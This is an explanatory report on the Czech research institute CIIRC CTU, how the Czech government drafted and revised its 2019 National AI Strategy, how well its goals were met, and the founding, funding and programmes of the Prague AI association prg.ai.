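# CIIRC CTU, the 2019 Czech National AI Strategy and the prg.ai initiative

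## CIIRC and Czech AI policy before the strategy

The Czech Institute of Informatics, Robotics and Cybernetics (CIIRC) is a research institute of the Czech Technical University in Prague (CTU) that works on artificial intelligence, robotics, automation and cybernetics. It opened in July 2013, but its founder, Vladimír Mařík, was discussing the idea with a prime minister five years earlier. Accounts of Czech AI policy repeatedly mention Mařík and his colleagues. They appear as advisers to ministries, first on Industry 4.0 (the automation and networking of factories), and in connection with both the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which the government approved on 6 May 2019, and the founding of prg.ai, a non-profit association that wants to make Prague a European centre of AI.

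The distinction between CIIRC, CTU and CTU's Faculty of Electrical Engineering matters in the run-up to the 2019 strategy, though accounts often treat the three as interchangeable. Three people from the faculty co-wrote the study on which the government based the strategy, and nobody on the author list belonged to CIIRC.

### An institute beside the faculties

According to the chronology on CIIRC CTU's website, Mařík, then head of the Department of Cybernetics at the Faculty of Electrical Engineering, made the first approach to the government in February 2008, when he took the idea for the institute to Prime Minister Mirek Topolánek. In 2009 the state set aside CZK 600 million for a building, but CTU received 104.5 million of that. A 2010 bid for EU funds won a promise of CZK 300 million, but the project never went ahead. CTU's Academic Senate approved the institute on 24 April 2013, and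 in September 2014 the government decided to pay for its two buildings directly from the state budget.

President Miloš Zeman and Prime Minister Bohuslav Sobotka attended the opening of CIIRC's building in May 2017. *In Prague's Dejvice, the building of the CIIRC CTU institute has been opened* (2017), a report by the Czech news agency ČTK, linked the institute's purpose to the digitisation of industry, one of that government's priorities. According to Archiweb's *On Tuesday, the building of the CIIRC CTU institute will be officially opened*, some academics from the university's faculties accused the rector of draining CTU's reserves to finance the project and tried unsuccessfully to remove him.

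About 140 people were moving into the new building at that point. A year later the institute had 200 employees, and by 2026 it had more than 300. CIIRC CTU now groups its research under industry, energy, smart cities and a healthy society, and uses AI as a tool in all four.

CIIRC's legal position explains much of the later confusion. Under the *CIIRC Statutes* (2013), the institute is not a legal entity, so its director signs contracts on behalf of CTU. The rector appoints and dismisses the director. Cooperation with a faculty requires a written agreement between the director and the dean, approved by the rector. The statutes also include an aim unusual for a robotics institute, which is to build analytical and forecasting capabilities as "effective knowledge support for decision-making authorities". Policy advice was therefore part of the plan from the start, though the statutes don't show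 whether anyone acted on it.

The Faculty of Electrical Engineering is one of the university's eight faculties, according to *CIIRC CTU* by RICAIP, an industrial research centre that CIIRC hosts. The faculty has its own dean, Department of Cybernetics and AI centre, which is part of the Department of Computer Science. The faculty and CIIRC overlap. CIIRC's founder came from the faculty, CIIRC researchers supervise doctoral students at various faculties, and CIIRC has been a doctoral training centre for this one since 2024. But a phrase like "experts from CTU" can refer to either, and telling which requires a person's name and the dates of their post.

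### The people and their posts

Mařík moved from the faculty to CIIRC. The Technology Agency of the Czech Republic, a state funder of applied research, published his CV as a member of its research board (TA ČR, 2020). According to the CV, he formed the faculty's Department of Cybernetics in 1999 and led it until 2013, then directed CIIRC until 2018, when he became its scientific director. The university's news service used the same title in April 2019, days before the government approved the strategy (ČVUT, 2019), and RICAIP was still using it in April 2025. Any work he did on AI policy in 2019 was therefore as a member of CIIRC rather than the faculty.

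Mařík's title changed in 2018 because CTU's rector, Vojtěch Petráček, dismissed him as director on 4 June. ICT Revue's *Vladimír Mařík odvolán z pozice ředitele institutu informatiky, robotiky a kybernetiky* (2018) reported that the rector cited mutual conflicts and objected to Mařík's talk of barriers and battles between the faculties and of chaos in the university. Skoupá (2018) reported in *Proti odvolání průkopníka robotizace Maříka se postavila stovka zaměstnanců jeho institutu* that more than half of the institute's 200 employees had signed a protest and some had handed in their notice.

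The quarrel is relevant here because the prime minister became involved. The institute's assembly of senior scientists thanked him, the education minister, the mayor of Prague and the Confederation of Industry for publicly backing Mařík, in a resolution that CIIRC CTU (2018) posted that June. In October a CIIRC member of the Academic Senate, Hlaváč (2018), copied into a university forum a Facebook post in which Prime Minister Andrej Babiš described his own efforts to resolve the dispute, which he had been following since June. Babiš later signed the foreword to the AI strategy. This is evidence that Mařík had access to the prime minister, or at least his sympathy, in the months when the government was preparing its AI policy, but it does not show what, if anything, Mařík asked for on AI.

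The two sides settled on 31 October 2018 with the government's help. New statutes gave CIIRC more independence and created the post of scientific director for Mařík. Ondřej Velek, until then the institute's secretary, took over running it. CIIRC CTU calls him the new director on one of its web pages, but on another says he was only in charge while a tender for the post was open. The slides that CIIRC CTU (2019) prepared for the Academic Senate in May 2019 still list him as acting director, so the second account is more likely correct.

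Three other CIIRC researchers recur in this report, though there is less evidence about their posts. Josef Urban, who works on automated theorem proving, led a CIIRC team that won two divisions of the field's world championship in July 2018. Jan Šedivý led the CTU student team that came second in the 2017 Alexa Prize, Amazon's chatbot competition. Josef Šivic, a specialist in computer vision, is credited with two prizes in 2017. The institute's chronology, the source for all of this, links them to CIIRC by 2017 or 2018 but does not give their arrival dates or posts.

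In December 2018 Michal Pěchouček was at the faculty's AI centre, not CIIRC, and he helped to write the government's study in that capacity.

### Why the government wanted a strategy

The impetus for a Czech AI strategy came from the EU. The strategy, *Národní strategie umělé inteligence v České republice*, traces the government's commitment to the Declaration of Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence of 10 April 2018, in which EU member states agreed to work together on AI. Two weeks later the European Commission published a policy paper, "Artificial Intelligence for Europe". On 7 December 2018 it published the Coordinated Plan on AI (*Koordinovaný plán v oblasti umělé inteligence*), which it had drawn up with the member states. The plan called on each member state to produce a national strategy by mid-2019, including investment measures and an implementation plan.

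Money probably explains the hurry better than the deadline alone, since a Commission communication does not bind a government as a directive does. The Commission wanted public and private investment in AI across the EU to reach €20 billion a year in the following decade, as Technický týdeník (2019), a Czech engineering weekly, reported. New EU programmes, Digital Europe and Horizon Europe, were due to start in 2021, and the government modelled the strategy's chapters on the Coordinated Plan so that the country could draw on these programmes. The Ministry of Industry and Trade (Ministerstvo průmyslu a obchodu) made the same argument in *Předkládací zpráva*, its covering report to the draft strategy, and added that the country wanted to bid for a pan-European digital innovation centre.

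The goals of Digital Czechia, the digitisation programme the government adopted on 3 October 2018, already included supporting AI and taking part in the EU's initiative. The government had also ordered a study of the state of Czech AI.

### The 2018 study

The study is dated 10 December 2018, three days after the Coordinated Plan, so work on it must have begun well before the Commission set its deadline. The Office of the Government commissioned it, and the Technology Agency paid for it through a framework contract for research on the "fourth industrial revolution". The summary report, *Výzkum potenciálu rozvoje umělé inteligence v České republice* ("Research into the Potential for AI Development in the Czech Republic"; Faťun, Kučera et al., 2018), has fourteen authors from three institutions.

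| Institution | Authors |
|---|---|
| Technology Centre of the Czech Academy of Sciences | Martin Faťun, Zdeněk Kučera, Michal Pazour, Ondřej Pecha, Tomáš Vondrák |
| AI Centre, Faculty of Electrical Engineering, CTU | Luboš Král, Michal Pěchouček, Jiří Vokřínek |
| Institute of State and Law of the Czech Academy of Sciences | Alžběta Krausová, Ján Matejka, Alex Ivančo, Eva Fialová, Veronika Žolnerčíková, Tomáš Ščerba |
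| CIIRC, CTU | none |

Readers could easily come away with a different impression, because the funding note below the author list omits the faculty's name and credits only "the Czech Technical University in Prague". Mařík's seat on the research board of the agency that paid for the study is weak evidence of a further link, since the CV that mentions it dates from 2020 and a seat on an advisory board does not indicate involvement in a particular tender.

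CIIRC may still have contributed to the study through a workshop. After finishing their analyses, the team presented the main findings there and added to them. The summary report describes the participants as experts from the public, private and academic sectors, and CIIRC staff may have been among them. The author list would not show contributions made at the workshop.

The summary is based on three longer reports, which cover research, technology and business; the economic and social impact of AI; and law and ethics. The technology report is the most relevant to Czech research, and the three faculty authors come first in its author list. No Czech research database had a category for AI, so Král, Pěchouček and colleagues (2018), in *Analýza pozice České republiky v oblasti technologického rozvoje umělé inteligence*, defined the field by its methods, from machine learning and symbolic reasoning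 to computer vision, control theory and game theory, and left out general AI. They then searched the titles, abstracts and keyword fields in the state's register of research projects for matching English keywords. A separate step for robotics picked up projects that used both "robot" and "intelligence". They also ran separate searches for scientific publications, patents and EU projects, and compared the results with those of other countries, including Finland, Germany, the United States, China and Singapore.

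Searching by keyword is a reasonable way to count unlabelled projects, but the totals depend on the word list. The search would miss a robotics project whose abstract never mentioned intelligence, unless the abstract contained another keyword on the list. The figures are more useful for showing trends than as exact totals.

On those figures, public support for AI research was about CZK 260 million in 2017, roughly double the 2007 level, and seemed likely to exceed CZK 400 million in 2018. Universities received almost 80 per cent of the support between 2015 and 2017. Eight public funders contributed, but none had a programme specifically for AI.

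Annual Czech output of AI papers had roughly tripled since 2005, but Czech science as a whole had grown at about the same rate, so research was not shifting towards AI as it was in the United States or Japan. Adjusted for field, citations of Czech AI papers were above the world average and well above the Czech average for all subjects, but below the average of the fifteen older EU members. Czech AI researchers wrote a smaller share of their papers with foreign institutions than Czech scientists did overall. There were very few patent applications for a country of this size, and universities filed most of them, whereas companies do elsewhere. Firms based abroad owned a considerable share of the patents with Czech inventors.

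The team concluded that public AI research was strong and covered every important topic. Its greatest weakness was staffing, because companies were hiring away many researchers and Czech institutions could not pay enough to attract well-known foreigners. The praise should be read with some caution, since three of the authors worked in the field they were assessing. Of the four model projects in the technology report, three came wholly or partly from their own faculty: a network-security start-up that Cisco bought, the poker program DeepStack, and research on driverless cars for Toyota. The fourth came from Plzeň. The summary also conflicts with the main text in places. It lists as a strength applied research aimed at the sectors where AI will have the greatest impact, but according to the main text, the sectors most exposed to AI (administration, mining and trade) had the fewest projects.

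The other two reports informed the strategy's chapters on work and law. The team estimated that in 11 per cent of occupations, machines could take over more than half of the required skills within five years. The lawyers found that Czech law did not yet allow tests of vehicles with a higher degree of autonomy.

Faťun and colleagues list CIIRC in their study among the new research centres with a focus on AI, along with CTU's separate Research Center for Informatics and a centre in Plzeň. They also count the lack of a strong Czech AI association, and of any involvement in European ones such as CLAIRE, a network of AI laboratories, among the country's weaknesses. In January 2019 Czech academic teams set up a national platform, AICZECHIA, with Mařík as its first head, and in February CLAIRE opened a Prague office at CIIRC. The timing is consistent with a response to the study, but both plans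 could easily have been under way already.

### The order to write a strategy

The team listed the lack of a national AI strategy as the first of the country's weaknesses and proposed preparing one as the first step. In resolution no. 82, the government took note of the study and instructed the Ministry of Industry and Trade to write a strategy by 30 April 2019, two months before the EU's deadline.

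Resolution no. 82 dates from 28 January 2019. The entry in the strategy's list of source documents (Vláda České republiky) gives that date for the resolution but also says the government took note of the study on 28 February. The covering report by the Ministerstvo průmyslu a obchodu gives 28 January, and the numbering of other resolutions in the list confirms it, since no. 24 dates from 11 January and no. 104 from 4 February. The ministry therefore had three months for the job rather than two.

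The AI Platform of the Confederation of Industry and Transport, the country's main employers' association, brings together people from business, universities and the state administration. In mid-January 2019, before the order came, the Platform signed a memorandum with the Office of the Government, the ministry and the government's commissioner for digitisation that guaranteed the Confederation a part in preparing the strategy, Technický týdeník reported.

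## How the 2019 strategy was written and what CIIRC contributed

The Ministry of Industry and Trade finished a full draft of the strategy on 18 March 2019, seven weeks after the government had ordered one, and the government approved the final text on 6 May. The only drafter whose name is on record is Petr Očko, the deputy minister for digitisation and innovation. According to the Czech government's statement on the approval, *Czech Republic is heading the elite while introducing the AI strategy*, he prepared the strategy "with his team", and companies and academia took an active part.

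CIIRC does not appear in that statement or in the strategy's acknowledgements, where the ministry thanks academics and business people from three expert platforms: Prague.ai, AICZECHIA and the Confederation of Industry's AI Platform. It also thanks officials, experts from the Academy of Sciences and "other individuals", without naming any of them. The March draft already contains the same paragraph, so the platforms had probably done much of their work by then. If CIIRC's researchers contributed to the text, they most likely did so through AICZECHIA.

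### AICZECHIA

AICZECHIA dates from 16 January 2019, twelve days before the government ordered the strategy. According to the main source on its membership, CIIRC ČVUT's press release *Potřebujeme, aby Česko vystupovalo v oblasti umělé inteligence jednotně, říká AICZECHIA* (2019), the platform was open to AI researchers of any discipline. By June, it had 42 representatives from academic institutions and teams and belonged to CLAIRE.

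Eight members came from CTU: Michal Pěchouček, Jiří Matas, Tomáš Svoboda, Vladimír Mařík, Robert Babuška, Josef Šivic, Josef Urban and Jan Šedivý. The release lists a post only for Mařík. He, Šivic, Urban and Šedivý all had links to CIIRC by 2018, while Pěchouček was at the Faculty of Electrical Engineering. At least half of the CTU group was thus connected to CIIRC, but these members made up only about a tenth of the whole platform.

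Mařík's position matters more than the head count. He was AICZECHIA's temporary leader, and in June he proposed Jan Černocký of Brno University of Technology as its chair. So a CIIRC scientist probably headed one of the three platforms while the ministry was writing the strategy, although the release doesn't state when he became leader.

CIIRC's press office issued the release six weeks after the government approved the strategy. In it, CIIRC describes AICZECHIA as a platform that wants to become the government's academic partner in carrying out the strategy, but does not claim that AICZECHIA or CIIRC wrote any of it. Because an institute that had drafted a chapter would normally say so, the omission is weak evidence that CIIRC did not have a large role.

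### What changed between March and May

For Prague's researchers, the most important change concerned the European centre of excellence. In the March draft, the Czech government proposed building the centre on Prague.ai, a group with almost the same name as prg.ai. The final text instead assigned the centre to a consortium of academic research institutions, based in Prague and coordinated directly by the ministry. The reason for the switch is unclear, but it opened the centre to any university that joined the consortium, including CTU.

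The ministry also widened the plan for a testing centre. In March the centre was to serve advanced manufacturing, CIIRC's speciality, but by May it could serve either manufacturing or transport. The final text also dropped the numerical targets for doctoral training. The draft had called for 40 graduates of an English-language AI doctorate by 2027 and 20 from a programme on AI's social effects, while the final text promises only the "first graduates" of each.

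Other changes had less to do with research. The Office of the Government replaced the Ministry of Justice as the lead on law and ethics. The final version dropped a proposed action plan on AI's effects on Czech society and a study of policies such as a higher minimum wage. It added goals for the courts, including automatic transcription of hearings. The draft had justified state intervention in the market "exclusively" by growth and competitiveness, but the final version omits "exclusively".

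Some of the revisions can be traced to the Confederation of Industry. On 3 April it sent the ministry eleven pages of comments (Svaz průmyslu a dopravy České republiky, *Připomínky Svazu průmyslu a dopravy České republiky k Národní strategii umělé inteligence*, 2019) and marked all but three of them as fundamental. It asked the ministry to mention a planned Mobility Innovation Hub, the Prague branch of an EU transport network, and cooperation with Israel and South Korea, and the May text includes all three. The text also adopts, almost word for word, its request to let research institutes outside the universities run their own AI doctorates.

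The Confederation also criticised as protectionist a line supporting complete value chains "in Czech hands". The ministry deleted it and added a milder line to another chapter, about value chains located in the country. The draft had called for public bodies to use open-source technology as far as possible, and the ministry added conditions to protect intellectual property. But it rejected the Confederation's request to let large companies into a programme for small firms and start-ups, and ignored the Confederation's warning that the state lacked the staff to carry out the strategy.

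Other bodies may have made some of the same requests, but the wording matches so closely that the Confederation's influence is hard to doubt. No comparable document from CIIRC or AICZECHIA has been found. Among academic institutions, the Academy of Sciences seems to have gained most from the revisions. "University know-how" became "academic know-how" throughout the research chapter, and the Academy's chair received a seat on the committee overseeing the strategy. The Academy's institutes also clearly stood to benefit from the change to doctoral training, which CIIRC, as part of a university, did not need.

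Comparing the two texts cannot show what CIIRC's people contributed before 18 March. A few passages in the draft could have come from them, but crediting any of these to CIIRC would be guesswork. The draft sets the goal of joining CLAIRE, which had opened its Prague office at CIIRC the month before, but CLAIRE had other Czech supporters. It also proposes a testing centre for manufacturing, a field in which several universities worked. An odder passage proposes running universities on the principles of controlling complex systems with the help of AI. This sounds like a cyberneticist's idea, but CIIRC was not the only institution working on cybernetics.

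### The seven chapters and the research goals

Each chapter has a lead body, a co-lead, and goals for 2021, 2027 and 2035.

| Chapter | Lead | Co-lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Research and development | Ministry of Industry and Trade | Research, Development and Innovation Council |
| 2. Research funding, investment and the AI ecosystem | Ministry of Industry and Trade | CzechInvest, the state investment agency |
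| 3. Industry, services and public administration | Ministry of Industry and Trade | AI Platform of the Confederation of Industry |
| 4. Education and lifelong learning | Ministry of Education | Council of Economic and Social Agreement |
| 5. Labour market and social system | Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs | Council of Economic and Social Agreement |
| 6. Law, ethics, consumer protection and security | Office of the Government | Institute of State and Law, Academy of Sciences |
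| 7. International cooperation | Office of the Government | Ministry of Foreign Affairs |

No university leads or co-leads a chapter. Chapter 1 also lists cooperating bodies, including the Academy of Sciences and the Confederation's AI Platform but not CTU, CIIRC or AICZECHIA. The ministry could add others later, but the strategy gave the Confederation a formal role in carrying it out and gave none to the academic platform that Mařík led.

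The goals closest to CIIRC's interests are in chapter 1, starting with the European centre of excellence. Očko described it as the seat of one of four planned European research networks, and Prime Minister Babiš said he had been lobbying other EU leaders for it for months. The government set 2021 as the deadline for creating the centre and an attached centre for research on AI's effects on the economy, society and law. Money for the preparations was to come from the Digital Czechia programme, the City of Prague, the participating institutions and private partners, but the strategy gives no amounts. A commissioner at the ministry was to coordinate the work.

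The testing centre and a set of fully working digital innovation hubs had the same deadline. The hubs help companies and public bodies try out and adopt digital technology, and at least one was to specialise in security and resilience. By 2035 the ministry wanted the centre of excellence, the testing centre and the hubs to form a single system linked to others across the EU. It also wanted Czech output in leading journals to rise by 100 per cent by 2027 and 300 per cent by 2035, but did not state a baseline.

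CIIRC stood to gain from these goals, which gave its researchers a motive to argue for them. According to its own press release, it already hosted the only Czech digital innovation hub for AI in June 2019 and had testing facilities for industrial production. However, the Coordinated Plan on AI had already put such centres on the EU's agenda, so the ministry would probably have included them anyway.

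### Safety, liability and ethics

In his foreword, Babiš calls for "safe and responsible" AI and makes the strategy's boldest promises on safety. He pledges to ensure the safety of driverless cars, robots and autonomous weapons, and to prevent discrimination, manipulation and misuse. The chapters contain no goal on autonomous weapons.

Chapter 6 is more modest, and many of its goals for 2021 are analyses and consultations. The ministry planned to review Czech law on liability for harm caused by autonomous systems and by collaborative systems, which work alongside people. The review was to cover trials and normal operation, pay special attention to systems that keep learning while in use, and consider compulsory insurance. On ethics, the Institute of State and Law was to help run an expert platform and forum to monitor legal and ethical rules, and individual industries were to have their own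 codes by 2027. Another analysis was to examine regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under supervision and adapted rules, and identify the sectors where they would be useful.

The most technical goals concern security. The ministry wanted a proposal for certifying the cybersecurity of AI products by 2021. By 2027 it wanted an interdisciplinary platform that would develop methods for checking how AI affects the safety and resilience of critical systems, and standards for evaluating AI systems objectively.

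The ministry does not consider risks from highly capable AI anywhere in the strategy, such as a loss of human control over advanced systems or their use to cause a catastrophe. The most closely related goals, on self-learning systems and critical infrastructure, deal with liability and reliability. The omission is unsurprising, since the technology report behind the 2018 study had excluded general AI from its definition of the field.

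### What the appendix figures show

The ministry added an appendix of figures after the March draft. Its academic half covers eleven institutions, and CTU is the largest on almost every measure.

| Measure | CTU | All institutions | CTU's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, full-time equivalent | 224.9 | 678 | 33% |
| AI researchers, head count | 366 | 1,014 | 36% |
| "Excellent" researchers | 41 | 167 | 25% |
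| Doctoral students involved | 143 | 416 | 34% |
| Total funding, CZK million | 380.9 | 946.4 | 40% |
| Czech project grants, CZK million | 124.3 | 340.8 | 36% |
| Institutional funding, CZK million | 46.6 | 218.6 | 21% |
| Funding from industry, CZK million | 100.0 | 135.3 | 74% |

CTU's AI teams received 26 per cent of their funding from industry, compared with about 6 per cent at the other institutions taken together. CTU's share of "excellent" researchers was lower than its share of all researchers. The tables do not define "excellent" or give the year of the funding figures.

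The tables do not list CIIRC separately. Each has a single line for CTU, which combines CIIRC with the Faculty of Electrical Engineering and any other part of the university that works on AI. CIIRC had about 200 employees in 2018, so even if all of them had been AI researchers, they would have made up at most 55 per cent of CTU's head count. The true share must have been lower, because the 200 included administrators and people in other fields, but the appendix does not show how much lower.

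A breakdown by subject does not settle the matter either, because the faculty's researchers worked on some of the same subjects as CIIRC. CTU had 17.7 full-time equivalents in autonomous robotics, 9.95 in modern production and distribution systems and 9 in automated reasoning, all fields in which CIIRC was active. The largest application area at CTU was autonomous transport, with 23.4 full-time equivalents, which suggests that the university as a whole lost nothing when the ministry opened the testing centre to transport.

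The half of the appendix on companies is less reliable. The Confederation approached thousands of firms and organisations, and 50 companies took part. Forty per cent of them did not disclose their turnover from AI.

### Criticism of the strategy

*AI policy in the Czech Republic* (Zaza, 2020), a policy paper for the European Liberal Forum, sums up the strategy in its subtitle: "Strong business focus, welcoming towards foreign investment". Zaza found that the ministry's main themes were competitiveness, research, infrastructure, skills and commercially viable innovation. Zaza's main complaint was that the ministry did not explicitly adopt the seven requirements for trustworthy AI that an EU expert group had published in April 2019. Zaza wanted later versions to cover human oversight, technical robustness and safety, and the traceability of automated decisions in more detail.

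The description of the business focus is fair, because the industry ministry leads three of the seven chapters and employers co-lead one of them. The criticism on ethics needs some qualification. The expert group published its guidelines three weeks after the March draft, and the ministry still added references to them in chapter 6 before May, as Zaza partly acknowledges. But the ministry only named the guidelines and did not turn their seven requirements into goals. It does not seem to have replied to Zaza.

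### Which goals were met

At the turn of 2022 and 2023, the ministry reviewed progress with the bodies responsible for each chapter. The results are in the strategy's successor, the Government of the Czech Republic's *Národní strategie umělé inteligence České republiky 2030*.

| Goals for | Met | In progress | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 39 | 38 | 13 |
| 2027 | 9 | 37 | 17 |
| 2035 | 1 | 18 | 5 |
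| Total | 49 | 93 | 35 |

About a year after their deadline, 43 per cent of the short-term goals had been met. Short-term goals most often went unrealised in research and development, industry and public administration, and law and ethics. Law and ethics had the most unrealised goals overall, while the chapters on work and education did best. These are the responsible bodies' own assessments, and "in progress" is a loose category. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* repeats the totals from the ministry's report, so it does not confirm them independently.

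Neither document gives a result for each research goal, but other sources cover the main three. The centre of excellence opened late, in 2022. Cedefop's *National artificial intelligence strategy of the Czech Republic*, a year-by-year record by the EU's agency for vocational training, dates the first step to March 2020, when CTU, Charles University and Masaryk University in Brno signed a memorandum supporting the centre. The ministry started the project that October, and funding from the national recovery plan followed in 2021. The centre's work includes methods for giving safety guarantees for high-risk AI systems. Cedefop describes the centre as a national project and does not say that it became the seat of one of four European networks, as Očko had hoped. CIIRC's part is again unclear, because the memorandum's signatory was CTU.

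The testing centre arrived in 2023, two years late and in a different form. According to the OECD, three Czech universities take part in a European testing facility for AI and robotics in manufacturing, with about €4 million in national funding and a similar sum from the EU.

The hubs also took longer than planned. The government chose its candidates for the EU's network of hubs in 2021, and by February 2023 Cedefop counted six Czech members. One of them, EDIH CTU, specialises in AI and machine learning, and another in advanced manufacturing. The OECD lists CIIRC among the country's key AI initiatives, with funding of about €21 million, but the institute opened six years before the strategy.

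## The founding and work of prg.ai

CTU, Charles University, the Czech Academy of Sciences and the City of Prague launched prg.ai on 16 May 2019, ten days after the government approved the strategy. That day their heads signed the *Memorandum o spolupráci při budování pražského AI superhubu* (2019), an agreement to work together on a "Prague AI superhub". CIIRC was not a signatory, and the text does not mention it.

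The absence of a separate CIIRC signature proves little on its own, because the rector signed for the whole university and the Faculty of Electrical Engineering didn't sign either. The names of the people who planned and presented prg.ai are better evidence, and they suggest that the faculties were behind it.

### Who founded it

The launch press release, Charles University's *Praha chce přitáhnout experty na umělou inteligenci* (2019), names one co-founder, Michal Pěchouček of the Faculty of Electrical Engineering. Uhlíková (2019), in an article with the same title, also called him a co-founder and reported that he was inspired by AI centres in North America and Britain. The faculty's biography of him, the AI Center's *Michal Pěchouček*, goes further, crediting him with starting the initiative.

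prg.ai also counts its first director, Lenka Kučerová, among its founders. In 2019 Ondřej Bojar, Pavel Juruš, Pavel Kordík and Ladislav Krištoufek presented the plans in a set of slides. Bojar came from Charles University's Faculty of Mathematics and Physics, Juruš from the Academy's Institute of Computer Science, Kordík from CTU's Faculty of Information Technology and Krištoufek from Charles University's Faculty of Social Sciences. None of these people worked at CIIRC.

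Vojtěch Petráček signed for CTU, less than a year after he dismissed Mařík as CIIRC's director. Their quarrel may help explain why CIIRC was so inconspicuous at the launch, but there is no direct evidence of this.

### The memorandum and the association

The four signatories agreed on eight aims:

1. Strengthen AI research and development so that Prague can compete worldwide.
2. Present AI research and its uses to the public.
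3. Create conditions in which talented scientists will consider an academic career in AI, above all in Prague or elsewhere in the country.
4. Work with research organisations and make Prague attractive to foreign AI specialists.
5. Promote the study of AI at universities and improve the conditions for it.
6. Attract investment from leading international companies and other foreign and domestic sources.
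7. Encourage AI start-ups, new jobs and the use of AI in Czech industry.
8. Cooperate with companies, the public sector and international institutions.

None of these has a number, deadline or budget. Cooperation is voluntary, decisions require consensus, and each signatory may run its own AI projects outside the agreement. The main practical duty is to share information, contacts and other resources where possible. The memorandum has no end date, but any signatory can withdraw. Read literally, one clause lets a single signatory end the whole agreement by writing to the others.

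The association is a separate legal entity named prg.ai, z. s. (the Czech abbreviation for a registered association), and it can employ staff, charge fees and receive grants. On its page for donors and companies, *Help create a bright future for everyone*, prg.ai dates its founding to August 2019, three months after the launch. The May press release had already used the Czech word for an association, so the organisers presumably announced it before they finished setting it up.

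The minutes of a Prague City Assembly committee, *Zápis z 24. jednání Výboru pro IT a Smart City ZHMP* (2021), list prg.ai's founders as Charles University, CTU, the Academy and the city. They are the best evidence without the founding deed, which would confirm who the first members were. A prg.ai press release, *AI is attracting companies, prg.ai intends to meet demand with new partnership concept* (2023), names the same four as founding members. The same institutions were therefore behind both the association and the memorandum, though the two are different legal acts.

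"Prague.ai", one of the three platforms that the ministry thanked in the strategy, was probably prg.ai. It is unlikely that two groups with such similar names were active in the same field that spring. The name was already in the March draft, by which time prg.ai's organisers must have been well into their talks with the universities, the Academy and the city. The ministry originally chose Prague.ai as the basis for the centre of excellence, which also makes sense if the group brought together the city's main research institutions.

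Still, only the name and the timing suggest that Prague.ai and prg.ai were the same initiative. The launch press release uses only the name "prg.ai". It describes the initiative as building on the strategy and does not mention any role in preparing it. If the two were the same, the credit for Prague.ai's contribution belongs mainly to people like Pěchouček and Kordík, which weakens the case that CIIRC helped write the strategy.

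### CIIRC's ties to prg.ai

The earliest tie between CIIRC and prg.ai is probably Jan Šedivý, the leader of CTU's Alexa Prize team. prg.ai's *About us* lists him only as a representative of the Czech Technical University, but *prg.ai newsletter #57* (2026) introduces him as a CIIRC researcher, and his link to the institute is older than prg.ai.

He may have had a say in running the association from early on. In June 2021 Jaromír Beránek, the city's representative, told the committee that he sat on prg.ai's seven-member executive board with experts from the faculties and the Academy. In the list of people, seven names come directly after the staff: Pěchouček, Šedivý, Kordík, Bojar, Václav Moravec, Juruš and Beránek. The list doesn't give their roles, but the number and the mix of institutions fit Beránek's description. If these seven were the board, someone from CIIRC held one of CTU's three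 seats.

The evidence for 2026 is much firmer. *prg.ai newsletter #61* (June 2026) lists Josef Šivic of CIIRC as a member of the executive board. He is not on the older list, so he probably joined later.

In the same newsletter, Kučerová calls CIIRC one of "our members", along with the Faculty of Electrical Engineering and Charles University's Faculty of Mathematics and Physics. This is probably shorthand, because CIIRC is not a legal entity and the founding member was CTU. The institute most likely belongs to prg.ai through the university, as the two faculties do through theirs. CIIRC clearly takes part in prg.ai now, and Šivic's seat gives it a say in decisions, but this does not make it a founder.

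### Who pays and who decides

Besides its executive board, prg.ai has a larger governing body, which in 2021 met twice a year to approve the annual report and strategy documents. Companies whose business is AI can join as members for CZK 50,000 to 200,000 a year, depending on their number of employees. Members can help shape programmes, start projects and meet potential recruits. Nine companies had joined by June 2021. In 2023 prg.ai added a partner scheme for firms that use AI in other fields, and signed up the consultancy EY, the law firm KROUPAHELÁN and the drug maker Zentiva.

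In its early years, though, the association relied mostly on city money. The Prague City Assembly's *Zápis z 13. jednání Výboru pro IT a Smart City ZHMP* (2020) records a pledge of CZK 15 million over prg.ai's first three years, with 3 million for 2020. Beránek said the 2020 grant would cover a little under half of what the association needed. For 2021 and 2022, prg.ai asked for another 9.5 million, including about 4.5 million for 2021. Kučerová listed other 2021 income of 820,000 from the Technology Agency and 100,000 in membership fees, which would put the city's share at 83 per cent, or about 70 per cent if private partners gave as much as they had the year before.

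The fee income is oddly low. Nine companies paying the minimum would have brought in 450,000, so either most of them had not yet paid or prg.ai introduced the current fee scale later.

Committee member Ivan Pilný objected to this arrangement in both years. He supported the idea of prg.ai but thought the city was paying for salaries and running costs without enough votes to protect its interests. Beránek replied that the universities' role was mainly research, that the city stood to gain the most from the results, and that prg.ai's priorities matched the city's. Beránek was not neutral, since he chaired the committee and also sat on the association's board, though as the city's representative.

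Pilný's point about voting power seems sound, because the main funder had one of the seven seats. His complaint about running costs is less convincing, since the organisation's work is largely courses, events and introductions, which all need staff.

In 2020 the committee backed the grant by six votes to one. In 2021 it did not, as only four of its eleven members voted in favour, and Pilný and one other abstained. The vote was only a recommendation to the full assembly, which was due to decide nine days later. The city evidently did not end its support, since the association's website still listed it as a financial supporter in 2026.

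### Courses, events and links with industry

The prg.ai Minor is a set of AI courses that students at CTU and Charles University can take alongside their degrees. Four faculties backed it in 2019: the faculties of Electrical Engineering and of Information Technology at CTU, and those of Mathematics and Physics and of Social Sciences at Charles University. CIIRC, a research institute, was not among them. The organisers wanted to reach students outside computer science. Bojar, who ran the programme, imagined a newly qualified biologist who also had a certificate in AI.

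prg.ai's certificate programme has stayed small. By October 2025, when the seventh cohort had started, 105 students had earned the certificate, 31 of them that year, according to prg.ai's *Journal*. Interest seems to be growing. Applications rose by 85 per cent in one early year, and prg.ai described the eighth year, in 2026, as a record. But prg.ai has published graduate numbers more readily than enrolment figures, so the drop-out rate is hard to estimate.

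Elements of AI, a free online course from Finland, has reached far more people. The association launched the Czech version on 24 March 2021 with CTU, Charles University and the Office of the Government. *Shrnutí výsledků programů a aktivit prg.ai, z.s.* (Kučerová, 2021) reported 3,200 registrations after eleven weeks, by which time a tenth of participants had finished. By January 2026 there were 37,288 enrolments and 11,498 certificates, a completion rate of 31 per cent. The course teaches the basics to the general public, so these figures are evidence of wider AI literacy, not of more specialists.

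AI Days, a festival that began in Brno, now takes place across the country. In *prg.ai Leadership Changes* (2026), prg.ai reported that the 2025 festival drew 14,000 visitors in 35 cities. The fifth festival, which began on 2 November 2026, had a programme of more than 200 events. The association also helps to organise the annual AI Awards.

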